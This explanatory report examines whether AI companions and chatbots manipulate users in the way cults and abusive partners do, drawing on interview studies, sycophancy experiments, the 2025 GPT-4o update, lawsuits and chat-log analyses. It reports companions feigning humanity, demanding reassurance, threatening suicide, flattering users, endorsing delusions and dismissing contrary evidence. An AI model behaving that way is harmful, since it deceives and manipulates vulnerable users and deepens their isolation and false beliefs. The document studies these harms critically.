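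She found the church's beliefs ridiculous throughout. Members kept telling her how much she resembled them or people they knew, and she found this too obvious to work. But by the end of the weekend she felt guilty about deceiving two women she had grown fond of, and she asked the friend who collected her to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies. Recognising flattery evidently gives only partial protection, which matters for chatbots because users generally know they are talking to software.

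Barker's *In God's Name* illustrates the later part of the sequence with the story of a woman Barker calls Amy. In her early twenties, Amy went to some yoga classes and moved in with the group that ran them. She found it friendly and loving at first but became lonely over time, partly because leaders might send two members to different parts of the world if they grew too close. When she voiced doubts, they told her to surrender more completely. She eventually took part in an attempted hijacking. Amy told Barker that at the time she would have followed anyone who gave her attention. The guru she was trying to please almost certainly did not know she existed, and the personal relationship she felt she had with him took place in her dreams. One woman's account can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can become devoted to someone who feels nothing for her.

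In couples, one person does the love bombing. Cleveland Clinic describes an idealisation phase of excessive affection, then a devaluation phase in which the love bomber demands more of their partner's time, resents being left out of plans and may try to limit the partner's contact with friends. The psychiatrist Dale Archer calls this conditioning, and The Independent's *Manipulative people hook their victims with a tactic called 'love bombing'* compares it to training an animal. The abuser rewards the behaviour they want with affection and punishes anything else with shouting or silence.

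### How little research there is

All this is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it. *Love-bombing* (Strutzenberg, Wiersma-Mosley and colleagues, 2017), published in a student journal at the University of Arkansas, describes its survey of young adults as the first empirical study of the subject. People who reported more love-bombing behaviour tended to be more narcissistic, less secure in their relationships and lower in self-esteem. According to the thesis behind the paper, *Love-Bombing* (Strutzenberg, 2016), they also used texting and other media more with their partners.

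Strutzenberg and colleagues surveyed people who love-bomb but did not measure the effects on recipients, which they left to future research. Their conclusion that love bombing may be a "necessary strategy" for narcissistic people with low self-esteem goes well beyond what correlations can support. Their questionnaire has since had some use, for example in *Turkish Adaptation Study of Love Bombing Scale on Individuals in Emerging Adulthood* (Çalışkan Sarı, 2026), but translating it doesn't show whether love bombing works.

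No one seems to have tested experimentally whether people do more to please after receiving a burst of affection and then losing it. The Unification Church's workshops come closest to testing the first step, the burst of affection. Members gave guests intense attention and, as Barker notes, were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom, but nine in ten guests still did not join. Because every workshop included the affection, we can't tell whether it led some of the others to join. People who say that an AI love-bombs its users are therefore comparing it to a practice whose effects are largely unknown.

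### Sixteen young adults and their companions

People now commonly compare AI companions' affection to love bombing. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), an opinion piece from the Bennett School of Public Policy, warns of technology that learns "to love-bomb at scale". Some products make the comparison easy. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, reports in *Counterfeit Companionship* that an animated companion in xAI's Grok app opened conversations by calling the user "my favorite person", before it could know anything about them.

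Chen and Hiniker provide the most detailed account of how such companions behave over time. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries, all aged 18 to 25 during their romantic relationship with an AI. The interviews averaged a little over an hour. Thirteen participants also shared screenshots of their chats, chosen in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation, so the researchers could read some of what those companions had written.

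Of the 16 participants, three had used Character.AI, three ChatGPT, two Replika and two Kindroid. Nomi, Xoul, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Leakshaven, BIMOBIMO, Maoxiang and CrushOn AI had one user each. Six participants had formed their relationship with a general-purpose assistant. The shortest relationships had lasted one to three months and the longest one to two years, and ten were ongoing.

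Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three patterns, the first of which they call manufactured intimacy. Companions pushed the relationship forward, agreed with nearly everything and presented themselves as real. One woman's AI ended an essay for her by thanking "my human partner", and the romance began when she asked what it meant. Another woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. A third, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of where she was, and it recommended a nearby restaurant where it claimed to have eaten on a business trip.

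The second pattern is co-dependence, in which companions expressed needs that only the user could meet. One repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it, and expressed disbelief when she swore that she did. When a young man complained to his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped the subject and asked what was worrying it. Companions also promised to be available at any hour and ended nearly every message with another question.

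The Moonies put Galanti in their debt by giving her things, whereas these companions created a sense of duty by asking for care. The effect may be similar, since either way the person feels she would be letting someone down by leaving. But neediness is tiring, and a person can come to resent it in a way she wouldn't resent a compliment.

In the third pattern, companions violated boundaries users had tried to set. Some kept turning conversations towards sex after users asked them to stop. One sent jealous notifications while its user was visiting her human boyfriend. In the most extreme case, a Character.AI character seemed a gentleman at first but later told its user that she looked like an idiot and objected to the dress she wanted to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened even though she knew it was not a real person, and she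 has been scared to try another such relationship. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill person in a novel, so it is poor evidence of what the company wanted.

That case contains both the charm and the later cruelty of human love bombing, but the cruelty drove the user away. Another participant's experience is closer to the theory. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to work to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay to continue, so the company stood to earn money from her efforts to regain his affection.

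Chen and Hiniker call designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" when they serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. They conclude that AI companions are designed to keep their users. Their evidence covers what the companions wrote and how users felt about it, but includes nothing from inside the companies, so it can't show whether anyone intended the companions to seem needy.

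The study also can't show how common any of this is. Its 16 participants were not a random sample of users. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Even in a random sample of that size, a single suicide threat would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%. Participants chose which parts of their chats to share, and a request for memorable moments will bring in more proposals and quarrels than routine chats. The study had only one to three users per product, which is too few to rank the products. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the behaviour kept anyone in a relationship for longer.

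### What flattery does to people in experiments

We have much better evidence about one ingredient of love bombing, telling people that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than the humans did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When other Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

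They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response to it, while others talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. One version of the AI endorsed the participant's conduct and the other did not. People who got the endorsement were more certain that they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Because people preferred the endorsing version, a company that followed its customers' ratings would end up supplying it, even though it made reconciliation less likely.

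It is harder to tell how much of the difference in willingness to repair a quarrel came from flattery itself. An AI that tells people they behaved badly may make them more willing to apologise than they were before, which would widen the gap between the groups even if flattery had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison with a neutral AI found no extra blame for the other person, which gives this explanation some support. Cheng and colleagues also asked people about their intentions straight after a single exchange, and many people who don't want to apologise at first do so a few days later.

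Cheng and colleagues also tried giving the same advice in a more neutral tone, and it made no difference. The effect depended on whether the AI approved of the person's behaviour. This matters for the comparison with love bombing, which mixes affection with approval. If the result holds for longer relationships, a companion could show any amount of affection without causing this particular harm, as long as it told users when they were in the wrong, for example when one owed her sister an apology.

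### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary training can make a chatbot flatter its users even when its developer doesn't intend it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. None of the checks before release tested specifically for sycophancy.

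Ratings are probably not the only cause. Public Citizen notes that researchers have also found sycophancy in models not yet trained on human preferences, possibly because the online text they learn from leans towards agreement. But the episode shows that developers can increase or reduce sycophancy. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its next main model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. After complaints that GPT-5 was cold, the company made it friendlier and said sycophancy had not risen in its internal tests.

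Those figures come from the developer and are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to the models people use now. In ordinary use, newer models appear to flatter less than GPT-4o did at its worst, but the benchmark by Yue and colleagues shows that they can still flatter readily when someone sets them up to.

### Warmth that never stops

Archer distinguishes love bombing from courtship by what happens once the couple is established. If the extravagant affection continues, the actions match the words and no devaluation follows, it probably wasn't love bombing. By this standard, many AI companions do not love-bomb their users. Replika advertises its companion as "Always on your side", and for many users that seems accurate.

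Constant warmth should make a companion worse at getting a user to do particular things. A controlling partner has power over a woman because he treats her better when she obeys than when she doesn't. A companion that is just as loving when its user visits her sister as when she cancels the visit gives her no reason to cancel. In conditioning experiments, animals and people generally keep up a habit for longer without reward if the earlier rewards came unpredictably than if they came every time. A user whose companion had always been kind might therefore also notice quickly if it changed, and give up on it sooner than someone used to an unpredictable one.

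But constant warmth could be very good at keeping people. A human love bomber eventually reveals himself, because his cruelty hurts his partner and her friends may see it. A companion that stays kind never gives its user that reason to leave. It also sets a standard that tired or busy people can't meet, and Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly lower satisfaction with social life among people who had used the affirming AI. Keeping users may be enough for a company that sells subscriptions, since it can make money from them without asking them to do anything else.

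The reaction to losing GPT-4o is some evidence of how strong such a bond can be. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, attached users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for those who paid. On one reading, people were paying to regain lost affection, which resembles the last stage of love bombing, although OpenAI had not planned to make them pay for its return. The users also got a large company to reverse a decision within days, which people under someone's control can't usually do. The protests came from the most attached users, and many others presumably accepted the new model without comment.

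A companion that is always warm now could still withdraw later, since whoever writes its instructions could make its warmth conditional. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants also described companions that were jealous, sulked or constantly demanded reassurance, which suggests that companions are not always steady. According to the theory of love bombing, a companion that is loving on most days and acts hurt on others would be more dangerous than one that is always kind or always unpleasant, because it would combine a strong bond with a way to apply pressure.

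### The case for steady warmth

Most people would say the best affection doesn't depend on obedience. Parents try to give it to their children, and many therapists aim for something like it with clients. The British psychologist Oliver James recommends "love bombing" to the parents of troubled children, meaning time alone with a child in which the parent goes along with nearly everything the child wants. A lonely person may simply benefit from getting some of this from an AI companion. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man who felt his family did not understand him, paid $40 for a companion that claimed to have had the same trouble with its own family. He said it helped his mental health. Public Citizen regards these products as unsafe, but it cites a survey of about 1,000 students using Replika in which 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had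 no comparison group, but even a few real cases among those thirty or so people would be important.

Whether the warmth is harmful depends partly on the alternative. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people are worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. A widow who would otherwise spend the evening alone might easily be better off with Replika, but still worse off than with an equally kind version that sometimes disagreed with her.

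Knox and colleagues also distinguish between giving people what they want now and serving what they want on reflection, giving the example of handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. Praise can work in the same way. A man who has just shouted at his brother may want to hear that he was right, but may also want to get on with him. A companion that only praises him satisfies the first wish and undermines the second. This objection applies to flattery rather than affection. The strongest remaining objection to affection is that it may keep people from leaving, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

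One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study used Replika while anxious about exams and college. When she told it she wanted to go out and talk to people, it said that might be good for her and that until then she always had it. After her exam, she decided she no longer needed the app. Its farewell made her doubt whether she should delete it, but the relationship still ended. Several years later, she logged back in to find old conversations for the researchers, and it told her it had missed her.

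## Whether an AI can lead a person on by small steps

Affection may keep someone in a relationship, but a controller usually wants more than company. Incremental commitment appeals to controllers because it starts with a small request, which more people will accept. Few people would hand their savings to a stranger on the first day, but more would lend him ten dollars, and some of those would lend him fifty a week later.

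### Why one yes might lead to another

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem, people work out their own attitudes partly by looking at what they have done, much as they would judge somebody else. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* uses this idea to explain why people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. A woman who signs a petition for the homeless may conclude that she is a helpful person and so agree to give up a Saturday for a food drive.

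Burger and Caldwell (2003) tested this in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* by paying some people a dollar to sign such a petition. The paid signers saw themselves as less altruistic than the unpaid ones, and fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive two days later. The dollar presumably gave them another explanation for having signed. If so, the early steps have to feel voluntary, whereas Biderman's interrogators got their first small acts of obedience through fear.

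People also like to be consistent, even when their view of themselves hasn't changed. A man who has told his friends that a course is wonderful will find it embarrassing to drop out. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so there is no audience, but a companion with a memory can remind him of what he said last month.

People may also continue because of the money and effort they have already spent. Someone who has paid $2,000 for two levels of a self-improvement course may buy the third so that the first two don't seem wasted, even though the $2,000 is gone either way. Money already spent differs from an exit cost, which he could still avoid by staying.

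*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) concludes that several psychological processes together affect whether agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. One of them is reactance, the urge to resist pressure, which can make the method fail. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) reports an experiment in which a small request generally made people more likely to accept a larger one, but not when the same person made both requests in immediate succession. Because a chatbot makes both requests itself, it might be more likely to succeed if it waited a day before making the larger one.

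### The experiments of 1966

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named this method the foot-in-the-door technique. In their first experiment, they asked 156 housewives in California to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Some had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports the results for all four groups.

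In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. About 17% of people asked outright agreed, according to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*.

| Large request | What happened beforehand | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour home visit | Answered questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Two-hour home visit | Agreed to answer, but got no questions | 33.3% |
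| Two-hour home visit | Only talked with the caller | 27.8% |
| Two-hour home visit | Nothing | 22.2% |
| Big garden sign | Accepted a small safe-driving sign two weeks earlier | 76% |
| Big garden sign | Received a small request on another subject, of another kind, or both | 47–48% |
| Big garden sign | Nothing | 17% |

The first experiment had fewer than 40 women in each group, so the gap between those who answered the questions and those who only agreed to answer them could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, a different person made the second request, and even people who had first been asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful became more willing to take the driving sign. A change in how people saw themselves could explain this, but loyalty to the requester can't.

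### How large the effect is

Later studies found a much weaker effect. The 1984 meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small first request and accepting the larger one was only 0.17. Ferguson (2024) found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations for requests that help others. The 1984 correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of Ferguson's estimate.

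In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, 22% of women agreed without any preparation and 53% agreed with it. The older effect size would have raised that 22% to about 35%, and the newer one to about 39%. Macmillan's textbook claim that the technique "often doubles or even triples" agreement therefore describes the famous experiments better than the research as a whole.

The effect may also depend on time and place. Yu-kai Chou, a consultant, describes on his website a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine that found the effect in only one of the two countries in 2003 and in neither by 2013. His account is second-hand, but it is a reason not to assume that even the pooled figures hold across times and places.

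Both meta-analyses found the effect only for prosocial requests, such as helping a charity, so they are weaker evidence about a demand for someone's savings. But controlling groups usually present their demands as service to others, and many of Barker's converts had joined hoping to improve the world. Ferguson also found that after doing something good, people were somewhat more willing to do something bad, as if they had earned it. So a good deed can make a later bad one easier even if the person has no wish to be consistent.

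Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found that students with a clear idea of who they were became more likely to agree to a larger request after agreeing to a small one. That makes sense if the method works through self-image, since someone whose picture of herself changes from day to day can't learn much about herself from signing a single petition. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict that confused people are the easiest to lead.

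### Five steps at 80%

A long series of steps loses people even when each step is easy. Suppose 80% of people accept each of five requests. Of 100 people, 80 take the first step, 64 the second, 51 the third and 41 the fourth, and 33 reach the last. In general, the gradual route brings more people to the end if

$$a^n > q$$

where *a* is the share who accept each step, *n* is the number of steps and *q* is the share who would accept the last request outright.

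If 33 of 100 people accept the last request after a series of smaller ones, the effect of the gradual route depends on how many would have accepted that request outright. If only 10 would have, the gradual route gained 23 people, and at least that many must have changed their minds along the way. If 50 would have, it lost 17, and all 33 who finished may have been willing from the start, with the earlier steps only filtering out the others. A recruiter may still find this filter useful because it identifies committed people without alarming the rest.

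An observer who sees only the people who finished can't tell whether the small steps persuaded them or filtered out those who were less willing. Either way, those who remain have said yes five times and may sincerely describe being drawn in little by little. The same problem affects the Unification Church's workshops, which had no comparison group of guests invited to join on the first evening. A fair test randomly assigns people to the gradual route or the outright request, and counts those who drop out early as refusals.

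A chatbot could use many more, smaller steps than a recruiter has time for, but this makes little difference if the share of people who refuse a step falls only in proportion to its size. In that case, ten steps that 90% of people accept each time bring 35 people in 100 to the end, and 50 smaller steps that 98% accept bring 36. Smaller steps make a large difference only if people stop noticing them, or if agreeing to each step makes people more likely to agree to the next. The experiments suggest that agreeing does have this effect modestly, at least for one step.

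### Chatbots and robots that ask for a small favour first

Machines can make people more likely to agree to a request by making a smaller one first. In an online experiment with 153 people, published in 2021, the information-systems researchers Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian had a customer-service chatbot ask users for feedback. More users agreed if the chatbot had first asked for something smaller. *A Matter of Height* (2025), a study of how a robotic object affects compliance, cites an earlier experiment on a "robotic foot-in-the-door", which also found that people were more willing to help a robot after a small first request.

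Both experiments took place in a single sitting, and the larger request was harmless. They show that agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one even when the requester isn't human, but they can't show whether this effect would last to a fifth or fiftieth request. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was long enough to test a series of requests, but it varied the AI's warmth, not the size of its requests. A direct test would have a chatbot make increasingly large requests to some users over a month, and make only the final request to others who had talked to it for just as long.

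In ordinary use, though, the user makes most of the requests, such as for an email or advice, and the chatbot complies. If such conversations escalate, it may be because the model accepts each new idea from the user and builds on it, so that every exchange starts from a slightly stranger idea than the last. Companions that propose romance are an exception, because the software initiates the next step.

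### The Madison complaint

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother from Alabama, died by suicide on 9 June 2025. Her family is suing OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o deepened her religious delusions and encouraged her death. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the family filed the suit in June 2026 and that more than two dozen other lawsuits make related claims about ChatGPT. The sequence of events is the family's account, as journalists have relayed it.

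Madison began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for routine help with emails and expenses. According to Mondo's *Mlada majka izvršila samoubistvo zbog poruke od vještačke inteligencije*, she later began to address the chatbot lovingly, and it answered in kind, calling her "my love". She seems to have initiated this step too. She went on to tell it about past traumas and her mental health. One would need the chat logs to tell whether she volunteered these things or the chatbot asked about them.

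According to Mondo, Madison then came to believe that she had a religious mission, and ChatGPT confirmed this belief by calling her a prophetess and a mythical being. Slovenske novice's *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice* adds that the chatbot named itself Virehn. The complaint attributes more of the initiative to ChatGPT. As quoted in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*, it states that ChatGPT convinced her "that it was her friend, her love, and eventually her God".

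Both versions could be true of the same conversation. If Madison wrote that God might have a purpose for her and the model replied that she was a prophetess, the idea was hers but the model made it much bigger. To settle this, someone would have to find where each important idea first appears in the logs and see who wrote it.

Madison told ChatGPT she was afraid she was having religious delusions. It allegedly replied, "You are not delusional", and told her she was prophetic. This is the most damaging exchange in the reports, because she had begun to doubt and might have dropped out at this step, but the reply encouraged her to continue. The surrounding messages still matter, for instance if she had earlier asked for a story or told the chatbot to play a part.

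She withdrew from her family and friends, lost her job and, in April 2025, went into hospital after harming herself. When she told ChatGPT, it allegedly replied that she was not broken and had crossed a threshold. The model's interpretation of her hospital stay again turned a reason to stop into a reason to continue. Knowing the dates of its messages would help show whether OpenAI's unusually flattering GPT-4o update could have played a part. The update was released on 25 April, so it can't explain anything the model wrote to her before then.

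The reports differ most on the last stage. Mondo reports that Madison had become convinced she must die to rise again, and that the chatbot endorsed this. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that ChatGPT told her she needed to die to fulfil her destiny. According to Slovenske novice, she asked the chatbot on the day of her death whether she could go ahead, and it told her she could. A chatbot that agrees to a suicide has failed terribly whoever raised the idea, but it would have led her to suicide only if it raised the idea itself.

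OpenAI disputes the allegations and is defending the suit, IBTimes UK reports. According to Slovenske novice, the company expressed its condolences, said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychological care, and said it continues to work with mental health experts on its safeguards. *From murders to suicides*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI blamed the user's "misuse" of ChatGPT in the Raine case. If it made the same argument here, whether the user or ChatGPT took the first step would matter in court as well as in research.

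No ruling on the Madison family's claims had been reported when their suit became public in July 2026. They are suing in a San Francisco court that had coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) later gave the number as 33.

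In one of the later suits, the model allegedly chose the direction of the conversations. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. His family alleges that over three months it steered him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism. But a curious reader might move between the same ideas using library books, so to support the family's claim, the logs would have to show the chatbot introducing the darker ideas, or returning to them when he changed the subject.

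With complete logs of Madison's case, researchers could also see how often the model challenged her or suggested that she see a doctor, and what she did next. They couldn't tell how she would have fared without the model, since delusions can grow more elaborate without a chatbot. But they could test the model's part by repeatedly giving the same version of GPT-4o her messages up to each turning point and counting how often it encouraged her. If it nearly always did, the encouragement she received probably wasn't due to chance. If other models given the same messages usually urged her to get help, GPT-4o would have contributed a good deal to the escalation, in addition to her illness.

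## Whether an AI can control the information a person relies on

According to her family, when Madison wondered whether she was having delusions, she asked ChatGPT, which told her she was not. She could have looked up the symptoms or asked a relative instead. A chatbot can't block its user's access to other sources, so it could control the information she relies on only if she comes to trust it to explain them.

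### What a closed group does with information

A closed group limits what its members hear from outside, which Lifton called milieu control. It also teaches them a private vocabulary and discredits critics before members meet them. Leaders can later use what members have confessed, so a man who has told the group about an affair will hesitate to leave and criticise it.

Limiting a person's outside sources requires a closed setting, or at least control over how they spend their day, and a chatbot has neither. Confessions give a group power over a member because it can use them to shame the member in front of the people they live with. A chatbot has no audience like that unless someone gives it a way to reach one, though what it knows about a user may still make it more persuasive.

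The private vocabulary and the discrediting of critics require only that the person trust whoever interprets information for them. Suppose a woman believes her AI companion is conscious, and her brother sends her an article arguing that chatbots are not. In a commune she might never receive it, but at home she can read it, paste it into the chat and ask what to make of it. If the chatbot replies that the writer is afraid of what she has discovered, she can dismiss the article even though she has read it.

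*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who gave a chatbot articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress. The user could then see anyone who disagreed as part of the suppression.

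Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collects similar stories from the press. ChatGPT reportedly persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. Some characters on Character.AI posed as eating-disorder coaches and told teenagers that doctors knew nothing about the subject. The report acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. It gives examples of what chatbots have said to people but doesn't measure how often they say such things.

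The chat logs also contain private vocabularies. Some users and chatbots developed rituals and coded messages, and one pair worked on a new physics called "Stillness Wave Theory". A cult's special words gain force because a whole community uses them, while here only one person does. Still, someone who has come to describe her life in terms she shares only with her chatbot may find it hard to talk about her life with anyone else.

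### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Nature Mental Health* by psychiatrists and AI researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind and other institutions, is the most developed account of how a chatbot could distort a person's beliefs. It compares the process to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Here a chatbot takes the place of one of the two people, and it can do this without having beliefs of its own.

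One example is a worker whose team went to lunch without him. He asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are trying to exclude him. Training on approval has made the model inclined to agree with people, and it also adapts to the text it is given, so it tells him that his instincts may be right. It sounds confident whether or not it has any grounds. He takes the reply as an independent opinion from someone clever who is on his side, although it mostly restates his own suspicion more fluently.

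People give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already think, so he becomes more certain. In his next message he adds that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked in. The model reads the whole conversation before each answer, and more of the text now assumes a plot, so its next reply goes further. If the app has a memory, the idea of a plot may return the following week. As he grows more attached to the chatbot, he may also talk less to his colleagues, one of whom could have told him that they had simply forgotten.

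Impaired judgement speeds up the loop in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens a user's beliefs. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so fewer agreeable replies may be enough to convince them. They are also lonelier on average, which gives them more reason to use a chatbot and fewer people to check its answers with. Dohnány and colleagues think a milder form of the loop could affect anybody.

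Unlike a deluded human partner, a chatbot tends to back down when the user challenges it, which could help. In a case described in Psychiatric Times, a chatbot convinced a man with no history of mental illness that he lived in a simulated world, and told him to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family. He became suspicious when it assured him he could fly off tall buildings. When he confronted it, it confessed to manipulating him and 12 other people. The confession was probably no truer than the rest, since the chatbot was unlikely to have information about 12 other people, and it looks like more agreement with whatever he now suspected. So a user who begins to doubt what a chatbot has told him can get it to agree with his doubts, but someone else may have to raise them first.

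To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 short conversations about the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played the worker, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia. When either side's message was more paranoid, the other's next message tended to be more paranoid too. No human took part, and the researchers had told the simulated workers how paranoid to be and some of the chatbots to encourage it. The simulation shows only that two programs can make each other's messages more paranoid under those instructions.

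The article also cites a finding that fits its theory less well. In a general-knowledge task, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought a chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. If this holds more widely, an impersonal assistant could be as good an interpreter as an affectionate companion.

### Nineteen sets of chat logs

Moore and colleagues obtained the best direct record of such episodes. Nineteen people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or in some cases their families, donated 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They had another model label every message for 28 kinds of content. They checked 560 of the labels by hand, and 78% matched the human majority.

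About 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with about 15% of the users' messages. On average, 65% of a chatbot's messages praised or affirmed the user, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. About 21% implied the chatbot was sentient. In one log, a user came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

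The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, but that doesn't show that the chatbots led users into them. Chatbot messages are usually longer, so each has more room for a false claim. A count of how often the chatbots explained away contrary evidence would be especially useful, but the label for that, which appears on about 3% of chatbot messages, is unreliable. In a check of 20 messages, most human raters did not accept any as an example.

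The sample also limits how far the percentages generalize. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no logs from comparable people who stayed well. The 29% therefore describes what chatbots wrote during episodes that had already gone badly wrong, and would greatly overestimate the rate in ordinary use.

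Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's messages to study who was influencing whom. They compared a statistical model in which users and chatbots could each affect what the other wrote next with one in which the chatbot could echo the user but not affect what the user wrote. The first model fitted the logs much better.

In that model, a message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely, and its influence fades as

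$$\beta e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *β* is its initial strength, *λ* is how quickly it fades, and *t* counts the turns taken by whoever is under the influence. The influences of several messages add up, so if new ones arrive before the old ones have faded, the total keeps climbing. The table gives strengths in log-odds. An influence of 0.38 would raise a 10% chance of a delusional message to about 14%, and one of 1.09 would raise it to about 25%.

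| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

Users' effect on chatbots was strong but vanished almost at once, while chatbots' effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written, so it kept the idea going even when the user had moved on for a message or two. If this is right, starting a new conversation should help, unless the app's memory brings the old material back.

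All this rests on the order of the messages, which can mislead. Suppose a man spends an hour discussing his perpetual-motion machine with a chatbot and then asks for a soup recipe. Both write delusional messages during that hour and stop afterwards. The change of topic explains much of this pattern, but the model doesn't measure topic, so it could count some of the pattern as influence. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that order can't prove cause, and that an experiment meant to produce such episodes would be unethical. Radio and television also seem to have supplied the content of some people's delusions without causing the illness.

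### What happens when newer models get the same messages

Researchers can experiment on the chatbot's half of the loop without harming anybody. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 of these users' conversations and had newer models answer the same messages. They then used a judge model to check the replies for 16 behaviours linked to delusion. One group, which the researchers call delusional, covers mystical talk, endorsing false beliefs, and false claims to sentience or special abilities.

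The rate for this group was 86% in the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered again, the rate was 50%. It was 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20 and 16% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-4o rerun is a fairer baseline than the original replies because the researchers had picked these passages for the chatbot's bad behavior, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. The rerun also lacked the memory and hidden instructions of the real product. GPT-5.4's rate is still a large improvement on 50%, but newer or bigger models did not always do better than older or smaller ones.

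Longer conversation histories also led to more harmful replies. With GPT-5.4, adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. When they added 350 messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. This is good evidence for one step in the loop, because only the history before the user's latest message differed. Safety tests that use only short chats will therefore miss some of the problem.

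These models were replying to a conversation history that another model had written, one they might never have produced themselves. A better reply in a replay also can't show that the user would have believed it.

### How far a conversation changes beliefs, and for how long

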